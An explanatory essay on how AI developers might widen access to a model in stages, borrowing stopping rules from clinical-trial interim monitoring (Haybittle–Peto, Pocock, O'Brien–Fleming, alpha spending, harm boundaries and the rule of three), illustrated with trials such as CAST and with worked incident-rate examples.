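# Pre-committed stopping rules for widening access to an AI model, and the bias of stopping early

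## Staged access, interim looks and stopping rules

Staged access means giving an AI model to a small group of users first and admitting others once the developer has seen how the first group fares. An access stage is a period in which a defined group may use the model under defined safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, caps on use, or security checks on users.

An early case of staged access is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019 in versions of increasing size. OpenAI left time between versions to study risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company wrote that outside research and the observed use of one version would inform its decision on the next larger one. Access can also be staged by user group. The European Union's 2025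 Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, reproduced in English at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes among its examples of safety measures limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually based on monitoring after release.

The AI company Anthropic took that route in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Roughly 50 organisations had access in April. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. General release would have to wait for safeguards against misuse that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer had yet built.

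### Incident reviews and the three decisions

People report some of the problems that occur during a stage. An incident review is the meeting or process in which the developer works out what happened, how bad it was, whether the model caused it and how to prevent a repeat. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrowed a procedure from cybersecurity for handling such problems. Before release, the developer sets the triggers for action and names the people with authority to act. It then monitors use, passes worrying cases to those people and carries out any restriction they choose. Afterwards, it holds a review and uses the lessons to improve its preparations.

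A review must define serious incidents and exposure before it can calculate an incident rate. A serious incident is an event that meets a written definition of harm or near-harm, fixed before the stage begins. The definition should include near misses, which the EU code counts alongside serious incidents as grounds for reopening a risk assessment. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, counted here in sessions. It matters because ten serious incidents in a thousand sessions is a much higher rate than ten in a million. The developer can then compare the observed rate with a tolerable rate, the highest rate of serious incidents per session at which it would still widen access.

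Three decisions can follow. The developer can widen access to more users or more uses, as Anthropic did in June. It can hold access as it is, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Or it can halt access by withdrawing the model. According to announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable, and the company later restored it for a set of US organisations. That halt followed a US export-control directive, not an incident review, so it is an example of withdrawing a model but not of a review leading to that decision.

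O'Brien and colleagues describe restrictions short of shutdown: blocks on particular users, limits on how often anyone may query the model, and bans on particular uses. A developer can therefore halt access for one group while holding it at its current level for everyone else.

### Interim looks and the p-value

Medical researchers have faced a version of this decision for decades. In a typical clinical trial, they randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a control group, which receives a placebo or the existing treatment, and compare the two groups when a planned number of patients have finished. An interim look is an analysis of the data before that planned end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the ethical reason for looking early. The evidence may be conclusive long before the trial ends, and until someone checks, patients may go on receiving a treatment that the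 data already show to be inferior.

A trial in France and the United States tested whether the drug AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their infants. The researchers planned to enroll 636 mother-and-infant pairs. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides, reports the results after 363 births with a known outcome: 13 infants were infected in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group. The question at that point was whether this difference was enough to stop the trial early.

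Researchers usually answer this with a p-value, which is the probability that, if the treatment did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the treatment works. For the AZT data it is about 0.00006, or six in 100,000. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at this 5% level will still give a significant result one time in twenty, which is called a false positive. A false negative occurs when the treatment works but the trial fails to detect it.

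In a decision to widen access, a false positive means admitting more users although the model's true rate of serious incidents is above the tolerable rate, and a false negative means keeping people out although the true rate is below it. Keeping people out unnecessarily also does harm. Anthropic argued in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities for their own defence.

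### Why repeated looks mislead

The 5% false-positive rate holds only for a single test. A researcher who tests at several points, and stops the first time the p-value falls below 0.05, has more than one chance of getting a false positive. According to the University of Washington figures, the false-positive rate is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain to occur eventually.

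Five independent tests, each at the 5% level, would have a combined error rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The rate for five looks at one trial is lower, at 14.2%, because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results are correlated. If two looks fall at fractions *s* and *t* of the planned data, with *s* the earlier, the correlation between their test results is √(*s*/*t*). With five equally spaced looks, the correlation between the fourth and fifth is 0.89, so the fifth adds only a modest new chance of error. The correlation between the first and fifth is 0.45, so those two are much closer to independent.

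Stopping early causes the inflation. If a treatment has no effect, the running difference between the groups swings above and below zero, and most of these swings would reverse if the trial continued. A researcher who stops at the first large swing doesn't see it reverse.

Klim McPherson, a statistician, showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Website developers rediscovered the problem when they began comparing versions of a page and stopping as soon as one seemed to win. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives an example in which testing after every observation produces a false-positive rate of 26.1%.

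Incident counts are open to the same mistake. A developer might tolerate one serious incident per 100,000 sessions while its model produces three. In a stage with 200,000 sessions a month, the model would average six serious incidents a month, when the developer would tolerate two. If incidents occur independently, about 6% of months would still have two or fewer. A developer that checked one month, chosen beforehand, would therefore have about a 6% chance of wrongly widening access. One that judged each month separately, and widened access after the first good one, would have about a 32% chance of doing so within six months.

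McPherson's remedy was to require stronger evidence at each look and to write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. A stopping rule is a plan like this, which fixes when to look and what result at each look will end the trial. Statisticians have devised many, including the Haybittle–Peto rule, which requires very strong evidence to stop at any look before the last. A trial may stop early for benefit, for harm, or for futility, meaning that it has little chance of reaching its goal if it continues. Researchers usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, though repeated looks for harm raise the rate of false alarms in the same way.

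### Monitoring boards

In large trials, a monitoring board (also called a data monitoring committee) usually reviews the interim results instead of the sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial and often stands to profit from it. The board typically has three to nine outside experts, including physicians and at least one statistician, who meet once or twice a year. They see the results group by group and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision and almost always accepts the recommendation.

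The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, set out its current thinking on such boards in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). As Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* stresses, this is a draft and will replace guidance from 2006 only when the agency finalises it. Under the draft, board members should have no financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee, and should agree to a written charter before any interim analysis. Only they and the statisticians who prepare the figures should see the comparison between groups. The sponsor gets the pooled numbers, such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out.

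The case for keeping interim results from the sponsor holds even if the sponsor acts in good faith. A sponsor who knows that the treatment is ahead in one subgroup and behind in another can find respectable reasons to concentrate on the first. It might change the outcome the trial measures or whom the trial recruits. Each change could be defensible if made without seeing the data, but once the sponsor has seen them, the change alters the false-positive rate by an amount that nobody can calculate.

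An AI developer can hardly blind itself to this degree, because its engineers need the incident reports to fix the faults. But it could separate the staff who fix the model from the people who decide whether the record justifies widening access.

### How far the comparison holds

The main correspondences are these.

| Clinical trial | Staged access |
|---|---|
| Patient | Session |
| Adverse event | Incident |
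| Interim look | Incident review |
| Stopping for benefit | Widening early |
| Stopping for harm | Halting |

The comparison in the first row is only approximate. Patients in a trial are roughly independent of one another, but one organisation can run thousands of sessions for the same purpose and in the same way. A million sessions from 50 partners therefore carry less information than a million from unrelated users.

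The missing control group is a more serious difference. The FDA distinguishes between events for which a single case can point to the drug, such as certain rare blood and skin reactions, and events that some patients would have anyway, such as heart attacks in older people. Only a comparison with untreated patients can reveal a drug's effect on the second kind. AI incidents divide in a similar way. If a model deletes a customer's files without permission, the log may be enough to establish the cause. If a criminal uses a model to help write a fraudulent email, the fraud might well have happened without it, and the developer's logs do not cover the comparison group, people without access.

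A staged release can include a control group. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) treats the phased release of ordinary software as a series of randomised experiments, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old. Before starting, the company sets a budget *B* for total damage (a negative number) and a small tolerance δ. The algorithm then chooses how many users to add at each stage so that the cumulative effect *R* on those who received the update stays above *B* with probability at least 1 − δ. The design is attractive because the limit is set before the data arrive and the release can go faster when results are good. But it assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the update, and misuse breaks that assumption as soon as one attacker passes a working method to another. Developers also don't choose their vetted partners at random,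 so a clean record among 50 security-conscious organisations is weak evidence about the public.

A trial also usually tests one fixed product, while a model and its safeguards can change mid-stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode in which the company paused internal access, changed both the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited use. That is sensible engineering, but it leaves open how many earlier sessions still count as evidence about the changed system.

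Wider access can also change how people use a model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on queries after a long safe period. Users then find that software agents built on the model, previously too slow to be worth using, have become practical, and some use them in a political destabilisation campaign. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier record. Capable attackers may also evade the monitoring, so misuse could have occurred during a stage even if none was detected.

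### Stopping a trial and widening access

The largest difference between trials and staged access is easy to miss in the fourth row of the table. When a trial stops for benefit, many more patients may get the drug, but only after further decisions by regulators and doctors, who can examine the data for themselves. When a developer widens access early, that decision alone exposes many more users to the model. The model in the earlier example has three serious incidents per 100,000 sessions. If one lucky month persuades its developer to admit twenty times as many users, bringing usage to four million sessions a month, the developer should expect 120 serious incidents a month instead of the 40 it thought it was accepting.

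Data collection continues after access widens, however, and at 120 incidents a month a mistaken decision to widen it would show quickly. If the developer could then halt at once, a false positive would mean a few bad weeks. In this respect widening resembles raising the dose in an early drug trial, where the FDA suggests a pause for review before each increase. This is reassuring only to the extent that the developer can take access back, and doing so would not undo harm already done. O'Brien and colleagues warn that customers come to depend on a new model's capabilities, which makes restriction difficult in practice, and that restrictions on models anyone can download are largely unenforceable.

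A developer can only learn how a model behaves among a million users by giving it to a million users. Every decision to widen access therefore rests on partial evidence, read by people with reasons to hope that it is good. Trial statisticians would advise the developer to pre-register its thresholds, which means writing them down, dating them and lodging them where nobody can quietly alter them, before the first incident report comes in. Do thresholds fixed in advance protect a decision made on partial data when the data are incident reports and the company that wrote the rule also applies it?

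## The Haybittle–Peto rule and the evidence needed to widen early

The Haybittle–Peto rule is the simplest threshold that trial statisticians fix in advance. At each interim look, a trial may stop for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001. If no interim result is that strong, the trial runs to its planned end, and the researchers then test at the usual 5% level or very near it. A developer could use the same figure as its widening threshold, the evidence required to admit more users ahead of schedule.

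Statisticians often state the rule in terms of *z*, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. A *z* of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a *z* of 3.29 to 0.001, so a difference has to be about two-thirds larger to stop a trial early than to pass an ordinary significance test with the same amount of data.

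### Origins

In a 1971 *British Journal of Radiology* paper on cancer trials, J. L. Haybittle proposed a *z* threshold of 3 at interim looks and 1.96 at the end, according to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4*. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) made much the same suggestion in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a guide for doctors with no statistical training. They put it in a note at the back, among material they said these doctors could ignore.

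Peto and colleagues wanted the advantages of both frequent looks at the data and waiting until the end. Frequent looks allow a trial to stop promptly in the rare case where one treatment is much worse, while waiting gives a better chance of detecting a moderate difference, which is more usual. Their compromise was to stop early only for a result equivalent to a *z* of 3 (a p-value of about 0.0027), and otherwise to let the trial run to its agreed size or date. Later accounts vary on the threshold. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, credit Peto's group with a *z* of 3.5, and the now standard p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a *z* between the two.

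### Why the final test barely changes

Four interim looks at the 0.001 level raise the overall false-positive rate only slightly. If a treatment has no effect, each look has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, so the four together have at most a 4 in 1,000 chance. Adding the 5% for the final test gives an overall rate of at most 5.4%. The true rate is lower because the looks share data. Researchers who must keep the overall rate at or below 5% can subtract the 0.4 points and run the final test at the 4.6% level.

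*Creating Designs Using Haybittle-Peto Methods*, from the software company SAS, works through an example with two interim looks and a final one. The test is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the hoped-for direction. Without interim looks, it would need a *z* of 1.645 at the end. With a threshold of 3 at both interim looks, the final threshold rises to 1.650. The interim looks add about 0.25% to the maximum amount of data, but save about 13% on average if the treatment works as well as the researchers hoped, because some trials stop early.

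The addition that gives 5.4% is valid however the looks are spaced. A developer who can't predict how quickly sessions will accumulate therefore needs only to cap the number of looks, since each extra look adds at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### Three sets of thresholds

Two other rules from the late 1970s distribute the risk of a false positive differently. Stuart Pocock, a British statistician, used one threshold for every look, including the last. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming started with a threshold that is almost out of reach and relaxed it as the data accumulated. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values needed at five equally spaced looks:

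| Look | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 (final) | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's rule makes early stopping fairly easy but requires stronger evidence at the end. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) applies the rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, a p-value of about 0.04. Either of the other two rules would have counted that as a positive result, but under his own rule Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive".

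Pocock's rule also requires larger trials. In one of the University of Washington's examples, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients in each group. Four looks raise that to 168 with thresholds of the O'Brien–Fleming type and to 195 with Pocock's. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, found that the trial would need 702 patients with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and 838 with Pocock's. But Pocock's thresholds would have let that trial stop at its first look if the treatment had cut the rate of progression or death by 30%, while the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds would have required a cut of 48%.

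The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look *k* of five is a *z* of 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. This gradual decline avoids what the University of Washington slides treat as a logical inconsistency in Haybittle–Peto. Under that rule, a trial could reach a *z* of 3.0 at the fourth look and continue, then fall to 2.0 at the fifth and count as a success, although the evidence had weakened.

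The charge seems too strong. Researchers can still wait for more data at the fourth look but not at the fifth, so it is reasonable to require stronger evidence at the fourth. But this defence works only if the fifth look is final. A developer can always hold access at its current level and extend the stage, and if it does so until a test at the 5% level gives a favourable result, it is back to unadjusted repeated looks. To use the rule honestly, the developer has to fix the final number of sessions before the stage begins.

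### Alpha spending

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming figures assume equally spaced looks, which real monitoring boards rarely manage. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 patients, with seven planned looks and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth look *z* was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and after long discussion the board ended the trial almost a year early. DeMets and Lan recount that critics objected because the board had met when schedules allowed, not after equal numbers of deaths. It was also unclear what threshold would have applied if the board had added a meeting.

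Lan and DeMets had published a solution in 1983. Statisticians call the permitted false-positive rate alpha, and the two treated it as a budget. Before the trial, researchers choose a function that fixes how much of the budget they may have spent by the time a fraction *t* of the planned data is in. One popular choice, which gives thresholds close to O'Brien and Fleming's, is

α(*t*) = 4 × (1 − Φ(2.24/√*t*)),

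where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. When *t* is 1, the formula gives the full 5%.

Suppose researchers plan the final analysis for after 200 deaths and the board first meets after 58, so *t* is 0.29. The formula allows a 0.00006 chance of a false positive at that meeting, which sets the threshold at a *z* of 4.00. By the second meeting, after 110 deaths, the allowance has grown to 0.005. Software finds the threshold at which the total chance of a false positive at either meeting equals that allowance, a *z* of 2.81. The final threshold is 1.97. A function that mimics Pocock's rule, 0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*), would have allowed a chance of about 0.02 at the first meeting, more than 300 times as much.

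The board may meet whenever and as often as it likes, provided the timing does not depend on the results. A board that finds *z* just short of the threshold and calls another meeting for the following week has given itself an extra chance at a moment chosen because the results looked promising. DeMets and Lan report that, for the usual spending functions, the false-positive rate hardly changes even if a board more than doubles the frequency of its looks when it sees a strong trend. With a badly chosen function, however, someone determined to abuse the method could double the rate. The timing of incident reviews is harder to keep independent of the results, because an incident often prompts the review.

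### Pocock's case for strict evidence

In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* (2005), Pocock argued against lenient thresholds, including his own. His rule and the last interim look of O'Brien–Fleming both allow a trial to stop with a p-value of around 0.02, which he considered too weak because a trial that stops for benefit can change how doctors treat everyone with the disease. (Stopping for harm is different, since a false alarm usually does less damage.) Researchers could repair either rule by setting the overall false-positive rate at 1% instead of 5%, which for five looks lowers Pocock's threshold from 0.0158 to 0.0028. But he saw considerable merit in the simplicity of Haybittle–Peto. According to the James Lind Library, most trial statisticians came to favor strict thresholds of one kind or the other only in the late 1990s or early 2000s.

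Figures from Peto and colleagues show why strictness matters most early on, when even a large trial has little more data than a small one. They imagined 1,000 small trials comparing treatments that didn't differ and 200 comparing treatments that did. At the 5% level, about 50 of the 1,000 would give a false positive, and only about 50 of the 200 would detect the real difference, so about half the positive results would be wrong. On the same assumptions, a threshold of 0.001 would produce about one false positive and four or five true ones. Fewer than one in five positive results would then be wrong, but nearly all the real differences would go undetected until there was more data.

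Even a p-value below 0.001 may not justify stopping. The CHARM trials tested the drug candesartan in 7,599 patients with heart failure. At the fourth interim look, 260 patients had died on the drug and 339 on placebo, a 24% reduction that crossed the 0.001 threshold. The monitoring board voted to continue. By the planned end, 886 patients had died on the drug and 945 on placebo, a 9% reduction with a p-value of 0.055. Stopping early would have led doctors to overestimate how many lives the drug saves.

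Pocock also warned against applying the threshold when few events have occurred. With 66 events in all, a p-value below 0.001 requires a split of at least 46 to 20, or a 57% reduction in risk. Few treatments work that well, so such a result is more likely to be a smaller effect exaggerated by luck. The rule therefore suits outcomes common enough to give large counts within weeks.

### An example with two safeguards

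Harmful answers caught in routine checks could be one such outcome. Suppose a developer tests a new safeguard against its existing one by randomly assigning sessions to the two. It plans for 50,000 sessions on each, with five looks at the results, one after every 10,000. If the new safeguard proves better, the developer will adopt it and widen access. At the first look, the old safeguard has let through 240 harmful answers in 10,000 sessions, or 2.4%.

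To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* sessions, the developer calculates

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the rate for both groups combined. If the new safeguard has let through 200 harmful answers, the difference is 0.4 percentage points and the standard error 0.207 points. That makes *z* about 1.9 and the p-value 0.054, so the developer doesn't widen access early. If the new safeguard has let through 170, *z* is about 3.5 and the p-value 0.0005, so it may.

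The dividing line under Haybittle–Peto is 173. Pocock's rule would allow early widening at 190 or fewer, and O'Brien–Fleming would require 150 or fewer.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the new safeguard let through 200 harmful answers, and the rates stay at 2.4% for the old safeguard and 2.0% for the new one. At the second look *z* is 2.7, and at the third it is 3.3, just enough to meet the Haybittle–Peto threshold. By then the old safeguard has handled 20,000 sessions since the first look and let through 80 more harmful answers than the new one would have. Under Pocock's rule the developer would have acted at the second look, after 40 extra harmful answers instead of 80.

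The ethical objection to strict thresholds is that half the participants keep getting what already looks like the worse treatment for as long as the trial continues. *Bayesian adaptive design for pediatric clinical trials* notes that critics often call Haybittle–Peto too conservative, partly for this reason, since only an overwhelming difference can end a trial early. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a stroke trial in Brazil with a more lenient rule. It stopped with results from only 174 of a planned 690 patients because those who had a clot mechanically removed were doing better. The p-value was 0.004, which met that trial's threshold but not Haybittle–Peto's. The estimated benefit held steady when the researchers added the 47 other patients already enrolled, though so few patients were unlikely to overturn it.

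Peto and colleagues took the objection to its limit. Any trial that produces good evidence would have produced almost as good evidence if the last patient given the worse treatment had received the better one, so a doctor who sees the trend would struggle to justify that last assignment. The same argument applies to each earlier patient in turn, until no trial can reach a clear answer and future patients suffer for it. Peto and colleagues therefore proposed showing the interim results only to a small committee, much like a modern monitoring board. The committee would weigh the harm of an inconclusive trial against the harm of continuing.

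For a developer, acting too soon can do much more harm than waiting. Suppose a developer widens access from 20,000 sessions a month to 200,000 because it believes that the new safeguard lets through 2.0%, when the true figure is still 2.4%. It would then have 800 more harmful answers every month than it expected, whereas waiting would have added 80 once. How much weight to give the 800 depends on how likely the mistake is, which nobody knows exactly.

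A developer can also reduce the harm of waiting in ways that a hospital often can't. It can give the new safeguard to all its existing users on modest evidence while keeping access at its current level. That protects those users but ends the comparison, so any later decision to widen would have to rely on the data already collected. A less drastic option is to assign more sessions to the new safeguard from the start. Peto and colleagues calculate that a 65:35 split loses only as much precision as discarding 9% of the data.

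### What the rule leaves open

A threshold needs a chosen outcome to apply to. The ASCOT trial compared two blood-pressure regimens in 19,342 patients, and its main outcome was major coronary events. Partway through, a clear difference appeared in a secondary outcome, strokes, with a p-value below 0.001. After much debate the researchers carried on, and stopped some months later when deaths also differed significantly. The main outcome still showed no significant difference. Pocock thought the stroke result convincing enough to matter, but doubted that secondary outcomes should normally be grounds for stopping. *The World Health Organization ACTION-I Trial*, the protocol for a study of steroids in preterm birth, avoids the problem by specifying that the rule applies to two outcomes, deaths of newborns and deaths of any babies. A developer that tracks harmful answers in ten categories, and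 widens access when any one of them improves, has ten chances of a false positive at each look.

The measured outcome may also be a poor stand-in for what matters. Regulators approved several heart drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but a later trial found that patients taking them were more likely to die. A safeguard could similarly reduce the number of answers that reviewers mark as harmful while missing the few that would do the most damage.

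If the developer randomises by session, an attacker blocked by the new safeguard can open another session and may get the old safeguard. Randomising by account prevents this, but sessions from the same account aren't independent. If that doubled the variance, the *z* of 3.5 in the example would fall to 2.5, and the developer could no longer widen access early. Even if the new safeguard lowers the rate from 2.4% to 1.7%, that could still be above the tolerable rate.

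Crossing the threshold does not oblige anyone to stop. Under the ACTION-I protocol, the board only "will consider" recommending it, and Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat interim results as one piece of information among several. A developer can likewise cross the threshold and keep access at its current level without raising its false-positive rate, but widening access without crossing the threshold gives up the rule's protection against false positives.

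With enough data, even a small effect can produce a small p-value. With a million sessions on each safeguard, a fall from 2.40% to 2.32% would give a *z* of about 3.7, enough to widen access for an improvement that hardly any user would notice. The developer therefore needs a minimum difference as well as a p-value threshold, and the right minimum depends on how far it intends to widen access. Going from 240 harmful answers per 10,000 sessions to 170 offsets a 41% increase in use, so if use doubles, the total number of harmful answers still rises.

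## Stopping for harm when serious incidents are rare

A harm boundary is the result at which a developer must halt access. Trial statisticians usually require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, and the FDA endorses this practice in its draft guidance. Stopping a trial for harm mostly leaves future patients with the treatment they would have had anyway, and the patients in the trial did not volunteer to help establish exactly how dangerous the drug is.

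A trial can require much less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, as MERIT-HF did when it tested metoprolol, a beta-blocker, in heart failure. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) report that stopping early for benefit required a *z* of 3.5, while stopping for harm required 2.6 at first and 2.3 by the end. At first, the p-value needed to stop for harm was about twenty times the one needed to stop for benefit. The researchers were cautious because doctors had avoided beta-blockers in heart failure for fear of making it worse. The trial crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

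A trial can stop on weaker evidence of harm when few people already use the treatment. The CONSENSUS-II trial gave patients a rapid dose of the drug enalapril soon after a heart attack. It stopped early with mortality of 11.0% on the drug and 10.2% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). The data had ruled out a benefit, and few doctors used the drug in that way, so a firmer answer would have helped nobody. The board of the PROMISE trial waited much longer, until 168 patients had died on the drug milrinone and 127 on placebo. Milrinone improved heart function and the ability to exercise, and some patients might have accepted a higher risk of death in return. By the same reasoning, a developer could stop widening access to a new model on weaker evidence of harm if only a few partners use it than if thousands of businesses rely on it.

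### The cost of a loose boundary

A loose boundary sometimes stops a trial of a useful treatment because of a chance result. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of the drug atenolol after heart attacks, more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo, with a p-value of 0.05. The board let the trial continue. By the end, atenolol had reduced deaths by 15% among the trial's 16,000 patients.

DeMets and colleagues consider such a complete reversal uncommon, but harmful trends often fade. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the treated group's risk of coronary disease was 1.8 times the placebo group's after one year and nearly identical to it after four. The researchers still advised women with heart disease not to start the therapy, because the early risk might have been real.

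If a drug trial is stopped by mistake, the drug may never get another. A developer can restore a model within days, so it can stop on weaker evidence of harm than most trials require, though users lose access to the model in the meantime.

### The CAST trial

Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are about four times as likely to die as those without. By the 1980s many doctors were prescribing encainide and flecainide to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these two drugs and a third, moricizine, prevented sudden death. The researchers planned to enroll 4,400 patients. They tried the drugs on each patient until one suppressed at least 80% of the irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

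According to the University of Washington slides, the investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial were so sure of a benefit that they proposed a one-sided test at the 5% level. The monitoring board asked for 2.5% instead and added an equally strict boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman explain in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the board called this boundary advisory because it didn't want to be bound by it when responding to a harmful trend.

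In September 1988 the board approved the final monitoring plan and looked at its first results, with the two groups labelled only X and Y. Three of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 19 of 571 in group Y. That gave a *z* of 3.43, above the planned boundary, which would have been 3.22 at that point. But the 22 events were only about 5% of the number the researchers expected by the end. The board decided that they were too few to act on, whichever group was taking the drugs, and did not ask which group that was.

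The board's decision to continue the trial in September looks worse in hindsight than it was. Staff later searched the clinics for unreported events, and the September figures became 10 and 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial then, it would have been right about the drugs, but the evidence would have weakened as soon as the late reports came in.

By the meeting of April 1989 there had been 48 events, 35 of them in group Y, the group on active drugs. The *z* was 3.22, above the boundary of 2.97. The trial's staff had already analysed the pills to make sure nobody had mislabelled them. The board recommended dropping encainide and flecainide, and the sponsor alerted regulators and the public at once.

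| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cardiac deaths, April 1989 | 33 | 9 |
| All deaths, April 1989 | 56 | 22 |
| All deaths and cardiac arrests, final count | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

The trial stopped with about 15% of its expected events. DeMets and Friedman point out that if the board had waited for 25% or 50% of them before its first look at the data, the drugs would have harmed more patients. The board also had to consider patients outside the trial. Doctors already believed in the drugs, and if the trial had stopped with evidence too weak to change their minds, many more people would have kept taking them.

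The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found that non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in the two groups, so they gave no warning of the fatal ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a low rate of minor incidents means a low rate of serious ones.

Moricizine had looked slightly better than placebo in April 1989, so the board let the trial continue with that drug alone. It loosened the harm boundary to 5% and kept 2.5% for benefit. The researchers also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. In the original design, every patient took an active drug during that period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in it. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks and three on placebo, and the board ended the trial. A developer that starts counting incidents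 only after a settling-in period would likewise miss harm that the model causes during that period.

### The rule of three

About one in twelve CAST patients on encainide or flecainide died or had a cardiac arrest, so a few hundred patients were enough to reveal the harm. Serious incidents with an AI model may occur only once in many thousands of sessions. The *z* statistic works poorly with so few events, so a developer does better to count incidents and compare the total with the number expected at the tolerable rate.

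The simplest case is a stage with no serious incidents at all. If the true rate is *p* and sessions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* sessions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three thousand sessions without a serious incident are therefore compatible with an incident rate as high as 1 in 1,000.

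Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975, and notes that regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The 3 is specific to the 95% level, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for zero events that works at any level. For rare events it reduces to −ln(α)/*n*, where α is the chosen error rate, so at α = 0.001 the 3 becomes 6.9.

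The bound applies to the incidents a developer would have detected, which may be far fewer than those that occurred. When a treatment is said to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### Counting toxicities in early cancer trials

Early cancer trials have few patients and often no control group, which makes them a closer model for an access stage than CAST. Researchers commonly write the harm boundary for these trials as a list of counts. *Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* describes a trial of high-dose radiotherapy in which a 10% rate of unacceptable side effects was considered tolerable and a 30% rate was not. The researchers would consider stopping after 6 cases in the first 12 patients, 7 in the first 24 or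 8 in the first 36, and 10 cases in all 47 patients would count as too many. The plan limited the overall chance of wrongly judging a treatment with a 10% rate to be too harmful to 5%. The share of affected patients needed to cross the boundary falls from 50% at the first look to 21% at the last, much as O'Brien–Fleming thresholds decline.

*Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* describes a general method for setting a stopping boundary. The doctors choose the highest acceptable rate of harm and a higher rate that is clearly unacceptable. The statisticians then simulate the trial many times, adjusting the boundary until it rarely stops a treatment at the first rate and usually stops one at the second. In the Bayesian version, the trial stops a treatment when the probability that its rate of harm is above the highest acceptable rate passes a cutoff, usually between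 0.80 and 0.95. The pancreatic cancer trial *PIONEER-Panc* uses an acceptable rate of 30% and a cutoff of 0.80, so it stops a treatment at 5 cases in 10 patients, 8 in 20 or 12 in 30.

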